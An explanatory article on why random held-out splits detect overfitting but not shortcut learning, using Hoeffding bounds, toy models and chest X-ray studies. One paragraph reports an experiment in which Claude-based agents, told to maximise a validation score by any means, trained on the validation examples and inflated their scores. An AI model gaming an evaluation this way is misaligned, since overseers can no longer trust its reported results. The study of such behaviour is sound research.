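# Why in-distribution test sets and cross-validation do not reveal shortcut learning

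## Held-out test sets, overfitting and shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a machine-learning model gets answers right by relying on a feature that happens to accompany the correct answer in its data, and it makes mistakes on data where the two no longer occur together. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise almost perfectly which hospital system a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image. By combining this with each hospital's rate of pneumonia, it could make reasonably good predictions while having learned very little about pneumonia.

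People usually check a model by scoring it on examples it has never seen, but a model that relies on a shortcut can pass this check easily.

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one of a fixed set of categories. The correct category for an input is its label. Developers collect a training set of labeled inputs, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's decision rule until its outputs match the labels. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, point out that infinitely many rules fit any training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the algorithm finds.

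### The random split and the risk

Good performance on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, since the algorithm selected the model's rule to perform well on the training examples. A lookup table that stored every training image with its label would score 100% on those images and be useless on a new one. Developers therefore keep some examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and score the finished model on them. Usually they shuffle a single pool of data, train on one part and test on the rest.

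The pool comes from some source, such as particular hospitals, cameras or websites, with its own methods of collecting and labelling examples. Statisticians treat such a source as a probability distribution over pairs of input and label. The training distribution, P, is the source of the training examples. The deployment distribution, Q, is the source of the cases on which the model will be used. Q may or may not be the same as P.

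Test examples are in-distribution, or i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"), if they are drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. Examples from a different distribution are out-of-distribution. As Geirhos and colleagues explain, the i.i.d. condition holds when the training and test data are generated and sampled by the same mechanisms, which developers ensure in practice by splitting a pool of data at random. A random split makes the two sets resemble each other, but it doesn't make the pool more representative of data from elsewhere.

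The quantity that the test is meant to estimate is the risk, which is the expected error of a model on a given distribution. For a model *f* and a measure of error ℓ (for a classifier, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), the risk on P is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

Nobody can compute this directly, because it is an average over every case that P could produce. The test supplies an average over the *n* cases at hand instead:

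$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for the second number to be a valid measure of the first. The test data must be independent of the model, the test examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. According to MLweb's *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, the estimate loses the "warranty" that independence provides if developers have used the test data at any stage of training, including to tune settings.

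### What a held-out score guarantees

How many examples are enough? An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives an answer. It limits the probability that a sum of independent, bounded random quantities lands far from its expected value. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general two-sided form. When each quantity is simply 0 or 1, as with right and wrong answers, it reduces to

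$$\Pr\left(|\hat{R}(f)-R_P(f)|\geq\varepsilon\right)\leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε, which gives √(ln 40 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. With a probability of at least 95%, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy on P. If a classifier gets 95% of the test examples right, its true accuracy on P is very probably between 93.6% and 96.4%. The probability is over random draws of the test set, so if we repeatedly drew new test sets of this size from P, on average at least 95 in 100 would give a score within the margin. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

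This is a strong result because the tester has to supply only the number of test examples. The model's size, architecture and length of training do not appear in the formula. That matters for deep neural networks, the large layered models behind most current systems. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification*, a theoretical guarantee given before any testing would require "perhaps trillions or more" training examples for such networks, although they often generalise well from thousands. Practitioners mostly give up on such guarantees and certify the model afterwards, on test data.

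But the formula also does not depend on how the model reaches its answers, so the bound is the same for a classifier that responds to the state of the lungs and one that responds to a token in the corner of the image.

The guarantee also applies only to P, because its derivation uses only random draws from P and never involves the risk on Q. Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases from P and 40% of cases from Q. A test set of a million examples from P would give an error estimate within about 0.14 percentage points of 5%. More test data from P would make that estimate more precise, but it would not measure the error on Q.

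A score measured on P applies to Q only under an assumption about how P and Q are related, and that assumption cannot come from the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue more generally that a benchmark score supports a wider claim only together with further assumptions, which need their own evidence. Dominitz and Manski criticize the usual validation methods on similar grounds. They want evaluation to distinguish the populations that may generate the training data from those about which someone wants predictions, so that practitioners have to face the possibility that the future will differ from the past. Geirhos and colleagues hold that real-world settings rarely justify the i.i.d. assumption.

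### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem in which they trained a small neural network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images that kept this pattern. Its performance fell to random guessing on images where the corners no longer matched the classes, because it had learned to classify by location instead of shape.

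Location is a cue here, meaning a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training distribution but is not what the task is meant to test. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue, does well in-distribution, and fails where the cue no longer predicts the label. The intended rule, which here classifies by shape, is the one the designers want and holds across the conditions they care about.

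Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Localized Shortcut Removal* (Müller, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) uses "shortcut" for the feature rather than the rule, and many other writers speak of "spurious correlations" between a feature and a label. The distinction between feature and rule matters because a cue can be present in the data without any model depending on it. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a shortcut appears only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. In the stars and moons example, the network that failed was fully connected, which means that every pixel position has its own weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it applies the same small filters all over an image. It would have learned a different rule from the same training set.

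Shape and location both predict every label in the training images correctly, and the preference for shape comes from the people looking at the pictures. As Geirhos and colleagues observe, a network could not infer from this data which rule is intended and which is the shortcut.

### Four nested classes of rules

Geirhos and colleagues arrange decision rules in four classes, each lying inside the one before.

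The widest class contains all possible rules, most of them useless. "Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a rule that answers "star" whenever the image contains a white pixel. Since moons also have white pixels, the rule fails even on the training images.

Inside this lie the rules that fit the training data. Some of them fit it only by overfitting, that is, by fitting accidents of the training sample that do not recur in new samples from the same distribution. The lookup table is the extreme case. An in-distribution test exposes such rules, because the fresh examples do not share the accidents. (Some authors use "overfitting" more loosely, for any reliance on a correlation that fails at test time, and this blurs the very distinction at issue here.)

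Some of these rules also pass the in-distribution test, including both shortcuts and the intended rule. In the stars and moons example, at least three rules pass: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which works because the moons are smaller than the stars. In-distribution scores alone do not distinguish these three rules.

The innermost class is the intended solution, which also performs as intended on out-of-distribution tests. The table works through the example, with a lookup table added as an illustration. The lookup table outputs a guess for any image it has not stored.

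| Rule | Training images | In-distribution test | Positions changed | Sizes randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | chance | chance | chance | chance |
| Lookup table of training images | correct | chance | chance | chance |
| Location | correct | correct | chance | correct |
| Number of white pixels | correct | correct | correct | chance |
| Shape | correct | correct | correct | correct |

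Each of the last two tests changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was in training, so it rules out one shortcut but not the other. Passing a single out-of-distribution test therefore does not show that a rule belongs in the innermost class. Geirhos and colleagues require the intended solution to do well on all relevant out-of-distribution tests.

The scheme simplifies practice in one respect, because real models seldom solve anything perfectly. A rule can do well on an in-distribution test if it is approximately correct on the inputs that make up most of the probability under P, even if it is badly wrong on rare inputs. If 1 case in 200 breaks the link between cue and label, a rule that gets every such case wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

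### Who decides what is intended

The requirement above depends on what counts as "relevant". Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations. They add that for complex problems it is mostly impossible to write the intended rule down. If it were possible, there would be little need to learn it from examples. So a developer usually cannot compare the learned rule with a specification, and has to state where the model should work and test it there instead.

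Relying on a spurious correlation, which in statistics means one that is not causal, is not enough to make a rule a shortcut. Bell and Wang give the example of the tidal range and the brightness of the night. Both depend on the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other. Yet the correlation between them is stable, and a model that predicted the tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. A non-causal cue is dangerous when the model might be used where the correlation fails.

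Researchers in the field do not rely much on causation to explain why a correlation is undesirable. Bell and Wang surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations and shortcuts, and recorded one or more reasons from each for this judgment.

| Ground for objecting to a correlation | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
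| It is socially or ethically harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it for the task | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

A correlation can count as spurious on one of these grounds but not on another. For example, a pattern in a scan that no radiologist uses might still generalise well, and Geirhos and colleagues allow that in medicine one may want a model to improve on human performance rather than copy it. Generalisation is the most common ground and the closest to the definition of a shortcut given above, but Bell and Wang found that researchers who appeal to it rarely specify which distributions a model should generalise to. They cannot require it to generalise to all possible distributions, because any given correlation fails in some of them, so every correlation would be spurious. Even "natural shifts" is too vague, since a classifier might cope with photographs from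 another city but fail on those from another continent.

Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on where the model must work. If the X-ray model that recognised hospitals only ever read scans from those same hospitals, in the same proportions and with the same rates of disease, Q would equal P and the held-out score would be a fair estimate of its accuracy in use. Its developers might still object that it was not diagnosing anyone. If they intend to use it in a new hospital, the same rule is a shortcut, and a random split of the original scans contains no examples from the new hospital, where the model will fail.

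## Why held-out data exposes overfitting but not a shortcut

A model that has memorised its training scans will do badly in a new hospital, and so will one that relies on hospital tokens. Held-out scans from the original hospitals reveal the memorising, but the model that relies on tokens still scores well on them.

### Two gaps

Write $R_{\text{train}}(f)$ for the average error of a model *f* on the examples that trained it. Its developers know this number, but they care about $R_Q(f)$, the error in use. Adding and subtracting $R_P(f)$ splits the difference into two parts:

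$$R_Q(f)-R_{\text{train}}(f)=\underbrace{\left[R_P(f)-R_{\text{train}}(f)\right]}_{\text{overfitting gap}}+\underbrace{\left[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\right]}_{\text{distribution gap}}$$

The overfitting gap is how much worse the model does on fresh cases from P, the source of its training data, than on the cases it trained on. Developers can estimate it because they know the training error exactly and the held-out set gives $R_P(f)$ within a known margin. The distribution gap is how much worse the model does in use than on fresh cases from P. A random split cannot measure this, since every example in it comes from P. The term "distribution gap" comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), which splits a fall in accuracy in a similar way.

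In the stars and moons example, suppose Q consists of images in which the positions no longer match the classes. The errors are then as follows.

| Rule | Training error | Error on P | Error on Q | Overfitting gap | Distribution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 0 |
| Location | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 50 points |
| Shape | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The lookup table and the location rule fail equally badly in use, but a held-out set warns the developers only about the lookup table.

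A large distribution gap can have causes other than a shortcut. If the new hospital has an older scanner that takes blurrier pictures, a rule that uses only the lungs will also make more mistakes there. The gap combines the effects of every difference between P and Q that affects the model's performance, including any harm from a shortcut.

### Accidents and regularities

A random split exposes chance correlations because the held-out examples are a new draw. Suppose a training set has 20 images and a million yes-or-no features unrelated to the label, each of which matches the label on any given image with probability one half. A given feature matches on all 20 images with probability 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million, so we should expect about one of the million features to match perfectly. A flexible training algorithm can find that feature and reach zero training error. On held-out images,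 the feature matches only half the time, so the error rises to 50%.

Suppose a hospital token matches the label in 90% of cases under P. It will match in roughly 90% of both the training images and the held-out images, because both are random samples from the same pool. Reshuffling the pool changes which images are in each set but leaves both rates about the same. A rule based on the token therefore does about as well on the held-out images as it did in training.

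The held-out score isn't mistaken about the token. The token really does predict the label in P, and a larger sample would only confirm it. (How such cues get into real datasets is the subject of the next section.)

### A model with two features

*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) follows a shortcut from training to failure in a model simple enough to solve by hand. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two features that also take the values +1 or −1. The intended feature agrees with the label with probability (1 + γ)/2, and the cue agrees with it with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where γ and ρ are the strengths of the two features. A feature with strength 1 always agrees with the label, one with strength 0 agrees half the time, and one with strength −1 never agrees. The two features err independently. γ is the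 same in every source, while ρ can differ between sources.

Li's main example has γ = 0.55 and, in the training distribution, ρ = 0.80, so the intended feature is right in 77.5% of training cases and the cue in 90%. Li considers one possible deployment in which the cue has weakened slightly and another in which it is wrong in more than half of cases.

| Distribution | Strength of the cue, ρ | Error of the intended rule | Error of the shortcut |
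|---|---|---|---|
| Training, P | 0.80 | 22.5% | 10% |
| In use, cue slightly weaker | 0.70 | 22.5% | 15% |
| In use, cue reversed | −0.30 | 22.5% | 65% |

The shortcut performs better on both training data and held-out data, and it is the better choice for predicting cases from P. When the two features disagree, which happens in 28% of cases from P, the cue is right about 72% of the time. No rule that uses only these two features can have an error below 10% on P.

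On a held-out set of 10,000 examples from P, the shortcut's measured error would be 10%, give or take 1.4 points, and the overfitting gap would be close to zero. The distribution gap is 5 points in one deployment and 55 in the other.

More data from P makes matters worse. Suppose the training algorithm simply picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on *n* examples. With Δ = ρ − γ = 0.25, Li shows that it picks the shortcut with a probability of at least

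$$1-\exp\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{8}\right)$$

The proof uses the inequality from the previous section. Each example scores +1 if only the shortcut gets it wrong, −1 if only the intended rule does, and 0 otherwise. The expected score is −Δ/2, or −0.125. The algorithm can pick the intended rule only if the average score over the *n* examples is at least zero, and therefore at least 0.125 above its expected value. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most exp(−*n*Δ²/8).

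The formula gives a lower bound on the probability of 54% with 100 examples, 98% with 500, and 99.96% with 1,000. The true probabilities are higher because Hoeffding's bound is loose. A normal approximation gives about 99% with 100 examples. The same calculation applies if the developers use *n* held-out examples to choose between the two finished rules. A bigger held-out set would make them more likely to choose the rule that is wrong 65% of the time when the cue reverses.

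Regularisation, a standard remedy for overfitting, does not help here either. It penalises complicated rules during training, and its "ridge" form penalises the squares of the model's weights. Li applied it to logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and, in this model, outputs the sign of the sum. When the two features point to different answers, the model follows the one with the larger weight.

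If a pair of weights gives the intended feature the larger weight, swapping the two improves the fit to P, because the cue is the better predictor there. The swap leaves the penalty unchanged, since the penalty treats both weights alike. So no such pair can be the best one, however heavy the penalty. Li proves that the trained classifier follows the cue on every input for any positive ridge penalty whenever ρ is greater than γ.

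However, a predictive cue does not always produce a shortcut. If the intended feature is perfect (γ = 1) and the cue is not, the same training method gives the cue some weight but gives the intended feature more, so the classifier makes no errors at any value of ρ. In the main example, the classifier learns the shortcut because the intended feature is noisier than the cue.

Li's model has two binary features with independent errors, and its simulations test the theorems rather than real networks. But Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, found a similar pattern in image networks. They trained six networks to classify photographs of faces by gender, and selected the training photographs so that hair colour correlated with gender. The networks averaged 99.1% accuracy on held-out photographs with the same correlation,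 but 28.3% on photographs where the correlation had changed, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

In a separate experiment, Hu and colleagues trained the networks on people with blond and black hair and tested them on people with other hair colours. Average accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 87.8%. The networks remained fairly accurate on unfamiliar hair colours but failed when a familiar colour was paired with a different label. The researchers deliberately created these shifts, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how often similar shifts occur in practice.

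### Two deployments with the same training data

A cleverer use of the data from P would not reveal the problem. Suppose a developer has data only from P and will sell the model to one of two hospitals. The cue has a strength of 0.70 at hospital A and −0.30 at hospital B. The developer may train any model, tune it, score it on held-out data and repeat the split a thousand times. All of these steps use only examples from P and perhaps some random numbers, neither of which depends on which hospital will buy the model. The results therefore have exactly the same probabilities in both cases.

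No procedure of this kind can therefore estimate the shortcut's error in use. The true error is 15% at A and 65% at B, so any single estimate is off by at least 25 points for one of them.

Such a procedure also cannot reliably choose the better rule. The shortcut is better at A, and the intended rule is better at B. If the procedure picks the shortcut with probability *p*, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p* at A and *p* at B. At least one of these probabilities is one half or more, so in the worse case the procedure does no better than a coin toss.

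The argument does not mention the size of the dataset or the type of model. It would still hold for a developer with unlimited data who knew P perfectly. In the stars and moons example the rules at least tied on the in-distribution test, but in Li's example the test prefers the shortcut. (Models that do tie on held-out data raise a problem of their own, which a later section takes up.)

This argument does not make all possible deployments equally plausible. It shows only that any reason for preferring one over another must come from outside P. The objection that it proves too much is fair on the first point, since by the same reasoning no amount of past data can show that a bridge will hold tomorrow, and engineers build bridges anyway.

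Such reasons are often available. The developer may know that hospital B has no metal tokens, or may obtain some labelled scans from it. In Li's model even unlabelled cases from B would help, because the cue and the intended feature agree in 72% of cases from P but would agree in only about 42% at B. To notice this, though, the developer would need data from Q and would already have to know which two features to compare.

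### When the cue persists

One objection to worrying about shortcuts is that relying on a cue does no harm if it still correlates with the label in deployment, and that avoiding it lowers accuracy.

The objection is correct. At hospital A the shortcut errs in 15% of cases and the intended rule in 22.5%, so using the intended rule there would cause 75 more errors per 1,000 cases. Li includes this deployment as a control to show that a model can learn a shortcut without failing. The shortcut does worse than the intended rule only if ρ in use falls below γ, which here means the cue is right in fewer than 77.5% of cases. It does worse than guessing only if ρ falls below zero.

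But to rely on this objection, a developer needs evidence about Q, specifically that the cue will stay above 77.5% in use. A held-out score of 90% is evidence only about P. Getting evidence about Q requires finding out why the cue accompanies the label and whether that reason will continue to apply. A token that goes with pneumonia because one hospital admits sicker patients could stop being informative when the hospital opens a new ward.

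In this example, the shortcut lowers error by 7.5 points at A and raises it by 42.5 points at B. If the developer is unsure whether it will be A or B, the shortcut has the lower expected error only if the probability of A is above 85%. This threshold depends on γ and ρ, but whatever its value, a held-out score doesn't measure how likely A is.

The comparison also assumes that the intended feature is as reliable in use as it was in training. This holds in Li's model because γ is fixed, but in practice it is an assumption about Q that needs its own evidence.

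### How well held-out sets do their own job

Test set reuse is a well-known reason to doubt our earlier assumption that a held-out set measures the overfitting gap properly. Thousands of researchers may try models on the same benchmark, keep whatever scores well and build on it. The surviving models may then fit chance features of the test set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly when models are selected this way, even if the test examples stay hidden.

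*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for this effect in 120 competitions on Kaggle, where participants compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. Kaggle usually divides each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public score after every submission and can adapt to it, but their private scores remain secret until the competition ends. If participants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

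Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, one of which had over 35,000 submissions. In nearly all of them, each submission's public and private scores were close. Among the top 10% of submissions, the differences were sometimes larger than chance would explain, but they were typically below one percentage point. Five competitions had larger average differences. In one, the public and private test data came from different distributions. The other four had very small test sets or a test set with data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

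This is good evidence that held-out sets detect overfitting reliably, but it is not evidence about shortcuts. In most of these competitions, the private part was a random sample from the same pool as the public part, so an entry that relied on a shortcut would have scored well on both. Roelofs and colleagues do not study performance drops from distribution shift, but they suggest such shifts may be a more pressing problem than test-set reuse.

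Later checks mostly agree with these results. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reviews them and concludes that overfitting from benchmark reuse was, surprisingly, not the main issue. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) raises more concern, presenting competitions in which public and private scores clearly diverged. It chose some of these because they had the largest average differences, so they show that overfitting to a public leaderboard can happen, but not that it is common.

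Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect directly by deliberately tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks with randomly chosen settings, then selected the best settings twice, once with a separate validation set and once with the test set. Selecting on the test set raised the measured accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small language benchmark. The ranking of the models hardly changed. However, each search tried only 30 random settings, so the test set was reused much less than it would be by a whole field over years.

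In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight datasets over up to several hundred rounds. The agents saw their score on a validation set after each round, while the experimenters kept a separate held-out set hidden from them. Scores on the two sets stayed close for all eight datasets.

The experimenters then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Some agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on the hidden set. So fresh data from the same distribution did expose overfitting when it occurred.

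### The same images, collected again

In 2019, Recht and colleagues ran a more demanding test than a random split. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they chose pictures from a similar period on the same photo-sharing site and had crowd workers check them in the same way. They then ran existing models spanning a decade on the new images.

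Every model was less accurate on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could not explain this, since the margin of error on the new ImageNet test set was about one point.

Recht and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy mainly to the distribution gap, not to years of tuning on the old test sets. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had benefited from the most tuning. Instead, they lost less than older models. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The researchers could not rule out that reusing the old test sets contributed equally to every model's drop.

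They also showed that a small change in how pictures are collected could produce such a gap. They assembled three ImageNet test sets of correctly labeled photographs from one pool of candidates, varying how many crowd workers had to agree that a picture showed its class. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one of the three than on the original test set, and 2.1 points higher on another.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later measured the crowd workers' agreement again and corrected for a statistical bias in how the collectors had matched the new ImageNet set to the old one. The correction left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point fall in accuracy unexplained. The new images were evidently less like the old ones than the collectors had intended.

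These results show that a distribution gap of about ten points can arise even when experts try hard to keep Q equal to P. The original held-out scores did not reveal the gap. The results do not show that the models relied on shortcuts, because Recht and colleagues did not identify what made the new pictures harder.

The stable rankings offer some reassurance to anyone who uses held-out scores only to compare models, but a ranking that holds on slightly harder photographs may change when the link between cue and label changes. When Hu and colleagues changed the link between hair colour and gender, the network with the lowest in-distribution score had the second-highest score on the changed photographs. The in-distribution scores were only about a point apart, however, so small differences could have changed their order.

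### What the usual remedies do

Developers who see a disappointing result tend to try remedies for overfitting, most often collecting more data. This shrinks the overfitting gap because chance patterns average out in a larger sample. But Geirhos and colleagues observe that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows, even by orders of magnitude. If the additional data comes from the same source, it contains the same cue.

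A regularisation penalty that treats all features alike, as in Li's model, does not steer training away from the cue. Geirhos and colleagues mention penalties that use additional information about the training data to separate intended features from shortcut features. These penalties can work against a shortcut, but someone has to supply that information.

Testing on data from a new source is the only remedy in the table below that can reveal a shortcut, and only if the cue is weaker there.

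| Change | Overfitting | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain and test on a new random split | The model fits different accidents, and the gap between training and held-out error appears again | The cue is in both parts again, and the held-out error stays low |
| More data from the same source | The gap shrinks | The cue remains as predictive as before; if it beats the intended feature, training picks it with more certainty |
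| Regularisation | The gap usually shrinks | No effect in Li's model with a noisy intended feature; a penalty that uses information about the cue may help |
| Test on data from a new source | The error stays near the held-out error, unless the new cases are harder | The error rises if the cue is weaker there, and otherwise may not change |

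## How the same misleading cue enters both training and test data

A random split puts a misleading cue in both the training and test sets only if the full dataset already contains it. In the cases below, the cue entered the dataset through ordinary decisions about where to find data, whom to scan and how to label the results.

Researchers offer three kinds of evidence about such cues. Some experiments show that a cue predicts the label in the data, so a model could use it. Others show that a model scores worse on data from elsewhere, though the drop may have other causes. The most direct evidence comes from changing only the cue and checking whether the model's output or score changes.

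### Pooling hospitals with different rates of disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana.

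Zech and colleagues give two reasons for the high pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai. First, its patients were sicker. Most of its scans came from portable machines on the wards, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana scans came from outpatients. Second, its labels were looser, because the labelling software counted a scan as positive if the radiologist's report explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

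The researchers trained a convolutional network on pooled scans from NIH and Mount Sinai, keeping each patient's scans in a single part of the split. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen scan with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

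The pooled model had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from the two hospitals, but 0.815 at Indiana. Ranking the same held-out scans only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861.

A rough calculation shows how a rule that uses only the hospital can score so high. If the test set had the same rates of pneumonia as the full data, about 92% of its pneumonia scans came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of its other scans came from NIH. If we pair a random pneumonia scan with a random scan without pneumonia, there is a 73% chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both scans come from the same hospital and tie. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86.

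The pooled model's AUC was 0.931 on scans from both hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans and 0.733 on the NIH scans. The single-hospital AUCs are calculated by comparing scans from the same hospital, so recognising the hospital doesn't help. About three quarters of the comparisons used to calculate the combined AUC were between hospitals, and the model must have ranked roughly 98% of those correctly to reach 0.931.

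The lower score at Indiana is weak evidence by itself. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. Pooling may even have helped there, since models trained on data from only one hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756, although the intervals overlap. The held-out score was misleading about the pooled model's performance at Indiana, but that doesn't show the pooled model was worse than the single-hospital models.

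Zech and colleagues also showed that a separate network could detect the cue, correctly identifying the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test scans. The metal tokens helped, but the network did not need them. When the researchers divided each NIH scan into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the token would therefore leave most of the cue in place.

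To find out whether pneumonia models used this information, the researchers assembled five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a network on each cohort. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with equal rates for men and women. Only the share of cases from each hospital differed between cohorts.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out scans from both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
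|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and external scores were almost the same. A roughly tenfold difference in rates raised the internal AUC from 0.739 to 0.807 or 0.860, depending on which hospital had more pneumonia, and a 99-fold difference raised it further. All four increases were statistically significant, but none carried over to Indiana, where the AUC was 0.03 to 0.09 lower than for the balanced cohort.

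This is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a cue, because the researchers changed only how well the hospital predicted pneumonia. It does not identify which visual details they relied on. The evidence that this hurt performance at Indiana is weaker, because the confidence intervals there are wide and overlap. Still, a developer choosing by held-out AUC would prefer the model that scored 0.899, which had the lowest score at Indiana.

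Zech and colleagues also found drops in performance that this cue cannot explain. A model trained only on NIH scans scored 0.750 on held-out NIH scans and 0.695 on Mount Sinai scans. A model trained only on Mount Sinai scans fell from 0.802 to 0.717 when tested on NIH scans. Because each model was trained on scans from one hospital, it could not have learned to associate one hospital with more pneumonia than another. The drops could come from a cue within each hospital, or from differences between the hospitals' patients, equipment or labels.

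### Collecting each class from a different place

The source predicts the label even better when one source contains no cases. Many early developers of COVID-19 detectors took scans of infected patients from one collection and scans of uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) recreated this practice to see what the resulting models had learned.

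The first dataset combined 112,120 NIH scans, none with COVID-19, with 408 scans from a repository of images taken from scientific publications and websites. Of these 408, 312 were labeled as COVID-19. Predicting COVID-19 from a scan's source alone would give an AUC above 0.999.

The second dataset came from the Valencia region of Spain. One hospital supplied 96,270 negative scans, and the regional hospital system supplied 1,596 positive ones. The researchers expected fewer misleading cues here because all the scans came from the same region. But the two collections covered different periods and different sets of hospitals, and a scan's source still determined its label exactly.

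| Training data | AUC on held-out scans from the same dataset | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| NIH and publication pictures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

Since guessing gives 0.5, the first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the drop. It also occurred with simpler models. The published pictures might also have shown unusually clear signs of disease, while many Valencia patients had tested positive without visible signs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Valencia scans, counting a scan as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. With these labels, the AUC still fell from 0.973 on held-out Valencia scans to 0.74 on the other dataset.

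The researchers then looked for the cues, first with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers that indicate the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, and arrows that appeared only in the publication pictures.

Next, they trained generative networks to make negative scans look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the lungs in medically plausible ways, but they often added or removed side markers and altered the image borders too. The COVID-19 classifiers reliably assigned the altered scans to the opposite class. However, the lungs and the markers changed together, so this test does not separate their effects.

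DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a COVID-19-positive scan and a negative one and left the rest of each image unchanged. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative scan. For the positive scan, it fell but remained at about 99%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a larger effect than at least 99% of these swaps.

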